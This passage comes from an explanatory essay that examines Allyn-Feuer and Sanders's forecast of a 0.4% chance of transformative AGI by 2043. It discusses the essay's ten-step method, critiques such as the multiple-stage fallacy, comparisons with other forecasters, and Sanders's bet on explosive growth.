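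| 3. Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Cost | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, good robots | 60% | Breadth (physical work) | 2.3% |
| 5. Far more chips and power | 46% | Scale | 1.1% |
| 6. No derailment by regulation | 70% | The date | 0.7% |
| 7. No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | The date | 0.7% |
| 8. No derailment by war | 70% | The date | 0.5% |
| 9. No derailment by pandemic | 90% | The date | 0.4% |
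| 10. No derailment by depression | 95% | The date | 0.4% |

Together, the ten steps divide the probability by about 250, to about 0.4%. The cost step divides it by about six, fast learning by 2.5, and scale by a little over two. Algorithms and robots each divide it by about 1.7, and the five derailment steps together divide it by about 2.7. Without the derailment steps, which include wars and pandemics, the forecast would still be only 1.1%.

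### Loosening the definition

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to replace any probability they disagree with. Setting a step to 100% removes its requirement from the definition. The paper doesn't include the following results, but they follow from its ten probabilities:

| Requirements removed | Joint odds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots | 0.7% |
| Cost | 2.5% |
| Cost and robots | 4.2% |
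| Cost, robots and scale | 9% |
| Cost, robots, scale and fast learning | 23% |

The 9% is roughly the chance of AI that could do nearly all work that doesn't require a body, regardless of what it costs or how many copies can run. Dropping the requirement for fast learning as well raises the figure to 23%, which is the chance that the algorithms exist and nothing derails them. That is within the contest judges' range of 10% to 45%, although the judges' question included the cost requirement.

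These figures are rough, because the other probabilities would also change under a looser definition. The 2.5% is probably too high, because it keeps the 46% for chips and power, which is conditional on AI already being cheap. At $250 an hour, the trillion hours of work a year that count as deployment at scale would cost $250 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. Nobody could buy that much work at that price, so meeting the scale requirement would still largely depend on low costs.

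The 9% and 23%, however, are probably too low. If there is no limit on what AI may cost, developers can use more computation to make up for mediocre algorithms, so the 60% for algorithms should rise. They would also probably succeed earlier, which leaves more time to recover from a war or a depression. Sanders agrees that AGI in a looser sense is "much, much" more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI, though he doesn't give a figure.

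### Why AI would have to learn faster than people

People need 20 to 30 years of practice to become fully skilled workers. Much of that practice is sequential, since what someone tries next depends on how the last attempt went. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI to learn many jobs this way too, by acting in the world and correcting its mistakes. If AI took as long as people do, transformative AGI could slip to 2073 even if the right algorithms existed. Their forecast therefore requires a faster way of learning, and they estimate a 40% chance that one will be invented.

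Running many copies of an AI at once only partly solves the problem of slow learning. Sanders says the slow part is the cycle of putting the AI to work, gathering data, training on the data and putting the AI to work again, not the computation that updates the model. A thousand copies gather more data in each cycle, but they still have to wait for the results before the next cycle starts.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and determine who has won. Traffic simulations are less accurate, and real collisions are an expensive way to learn, so companies developing self-driving cars have paid for large test fleets and human supervisors. Feedback is slower still for a chief executive, and companies rarely appoint one with less than two years' experience, however clever the candidate.

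Christiano thinks this obstacle is much smaller. He estimates that existing methods need about 10,000 rounds of practice, with a huge number of copies practising in each round. If each round takes an hour, the practice would take a little over a year. He finds it hard to think of a physical task that gives no useful feedback within an hour. An AI might also learn research skills quickly, since at ten times human speed it could fit 20 years of experience into two.

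Christiano's estimate seems right for most physical skills. It doesn't apply to work where a decision takes a month to show its effects, because 10,000 attempts would take more than 800 years. For such work, AI would have to learn from far fewer attempts, as people do, or from a good simulation. Sanders accepts that AI may need very little feedback, but he isn't certain.

Another reason the 40% for the learning step looks low is that it may count a difficulty already included in the 60% for algorithms. Sanders explains the 60% as the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". If a realistic time means a few years, the 60% already accounts for most of the difficulty of learning fast enough.

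Learning speed also matters more the later the algorithms arrive. Sanders accepts that slow learning would be no obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023, since developers would have almost twenty years to train it. If AGI came in 2038, they would have about four years. With a deadline of 2100, thirty years of practice would fit unless the algorithms came after 2070.

### A delay of a few years

Each of the five derailment steps is the chance that an event won't delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which is higher than the chance that the event won't happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, but the risk of a depression causing AGI to miss the deadline at only 5%. For a severe war by 2042, the corresponding figures are 40% and 30%. So they expect about half of such depressions, and three-quarters of such wars,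 to delay transformative AGI past the deadline.

These shares are high because Sanders and Allyn-Feuer assume that any success would come in about the last five years before the deadline. If China invaded Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips in 2023, Sanders expects that AI companies would lose a handful of years while they found other factories, adapted their chip designs and built new plants. A five-year delay would make developers on course for 2041 miss the deadline, but those on course for 2034 would still finish in time.

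The estimates for the technical steps therefore affect the estimates for the derailment steps. Someone who expects the technology to be ready by the early 2030s should raise both, because the same war would then be less likely to delay transformative AGI past 2043.

A critic of the paper objected that the Taiwan risk doesn't fit well with the fifth step, because if manufacturers have greatly expanded chip production, much of it will probably be outside Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the war estimate might rely too much on where factories stood in 2023.

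The same critic asked how events could derail transformative AGI after the first five steps had produced it. Sanders answered that the derailments come earlier, while the world is otherwise on track. He also expects AGI to precede transformative AGI "by quite some time". That gap explains how, in the seventh step, an AGI that is very intelligent but too expensive for general use can warn people to slow down.

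### The same definition in 2100

Using the same definition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, about a hundred times their figure for 2043. If the forecast for 2100 used the same ten steps, the geometric mean of the step probabilities would have to rise from about 58% to about 91%.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer think twenty years is too short to meet their definition, but they don't consider it close to impossible to meet with more time. Asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought", saying the extra ten years would give more time to build chip factories, make algorithms more efficient, train AI on slow feedback from the real world and recover from setbacks.

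He expects the probability to follow an S-shaped curve over time, almost flat at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. By his figures, it grows by about 0.02 percentage points a year up to 2043, 0.26 points a year over the following decade, and 0.8 points a year for the rest of the century. The contest's 2043 deadline falls on the early, flat part of the curve. If progress runs fifteen or twenty years ahead of the curve, the probability under the same definition is many times higher.

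### The objection to multiplying the steps

Many readers suspected the essay of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, making an outcome look improbable by dividing it into many stages. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump later won, by giving each of six stages a 50% chance and multiplying them.

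One reader defended the method, noting that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. But a business can measure how many visitors pass each stage, and nobody has such data for AGI.

Christiano's version of the objection is more precise. If five independent quantities each have a 50% chance of being above their average, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32, but their sum will be above its average half the time, because a high value in one makes up for a low value in another. He thinks AI works more like the sum. Efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and a clever AI can manage with a clumsier robot.

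Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities are conditional. They also assumed no particular kind of algorithm in their steps, and averaged over a wide range of computing needs when estimating the number of chips.

The reply addresses a different objection, that the steps are correlated. Multiplying conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that all ten steps happen, but it doesn't establish that all ten are necessary. In Christiano's example, the conditional probabilities are also correct, but their product is one in 32 even though the outcome happens half the time.

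His objection is weaker against the steps that the definition requires than against those that are only means to an end. An AI that costs $500 an hour or can't do physical work doesn't meet the definition, no matter how clever it is or how many chips it has. But an AI that arrives in 2030 and learns a job in ten years meets the deadline without learning faster than people, and a very efficient AI might not need a huge expansion in chip production.

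The critic who raised the Taiwan problem also pointed out that the paper has five steps for bad surprises and none for good ones. He suggested three: an international race to AGI, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive AGI, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. The first five steps put the chance of being on track at 1%, and the derailment steps leave 38% of that, so the total is

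0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%

Even at 1% for each surprise, the total would be about 3%.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly allowed for such scenarios, that doing so gives much higher numbers, and that it is "very reasonable to do so". This is a large concession, but 5% is probably too high given the paper's other assumptions. A world off track would usually miss the deadline by decades, and a boom can't make up that much time. The paper's conditional probabilities also already account for some extra investment. The 1% version is harder to dismiss, and it is enough to move the forecast outside the range in the paper's title.

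### Forecasts with other definitions

Christiano doesn't often think about timelines for what he calls "this relatively extreme definition". He prefers to forecast AI with a given economic impact. Most other forecasters also use definitions that are easier to meet, so few of their numbers are directly comparable with the paper's 0.4%.

The research group AI Impacts has shown how much wording alone can affect a forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but they were 69 years apart.

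Both questions cover physical work and cost, and both concern what would be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it. The paper's closest comparable figure is 0.9%, its forecast without the scale step. The surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance by 2037 even on the question about occupations, where their answer was the more cautious of the two. A stricter definition therefore can't explain most of the gap between their forecast and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

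More recent forecasts often concern milestones that would come earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Neither milestone requires AI to do a tenth of the world's work.

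Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can do. On November 25, 2026, he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. His definition has no price limit and doesn't require robots, so someone could agree with him and still think transformative AGI is unlikely by 2043.

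The paper is harder to reconcile with the views of Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress than many of his colleagues. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, which is about as broad as transformative AGI. A median of 2040 means a chance of more than half by 2043.

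Erdil was less confident in 2023. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% in a year. Although the definitions differ, even odds by 2100 are close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 41%.

### Sanders's bet and his predictions for 2030

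Ted Sanders has bet on explosive growth. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett published a forecast that defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that raises world output or energy use 30% above any previous year's or leaves fewer than a billion people alive. Sanders objected that Barnett had estimated when developers would have enough computation to train an AGI, then assumed the effects would follow. Sanders thought the first AGI might need years or decades of improvement before it could raise output that fast.

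Sanders and Barnett agreed on a bet that summer, and the economist Bryan Caplan gives the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Sanders pays if world output or primary energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before January 1, 2043, and otherwise Barnett pays. Sanders staked $4,000 and Barnett $1,000, both in shares of a stock index fund at July 2023 prices. At those odds the bet favours Sanders if the chance of explosive growth is below 20%, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's 0.4%. The bet also concerns a different event, since AI could gradually take over a tenth of the world's work without raising output by 30% in one year.

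In the 2023 discussion of the essay, Sanders also made predictions that will be much easier to check, listing things AI would not do by 2030. They include driving in any country, teaching swimming, cleaning his home, working in a shop, running its own company as chief executive, and doing everything in his 2023 job at OpenAI. Most of these tasks require a body, so most of the predictions could hold even if AI improves rapidly at computer work. The prediction about his own job seems the most likely to fail, though Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee on any task suggests that the prediction still held in November 2026.

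He said self-driving cars could change his mind before then. If self-driving taxis operated across the United States by 2030 but remained rare elsewhere, that would fit his expectations. If the cars quickly learned the signs and rules of new places and so spread rapidly to every country, he would have a strong reason to raise his forecast, because this would show AI learning a physical job without years of practice in each place.
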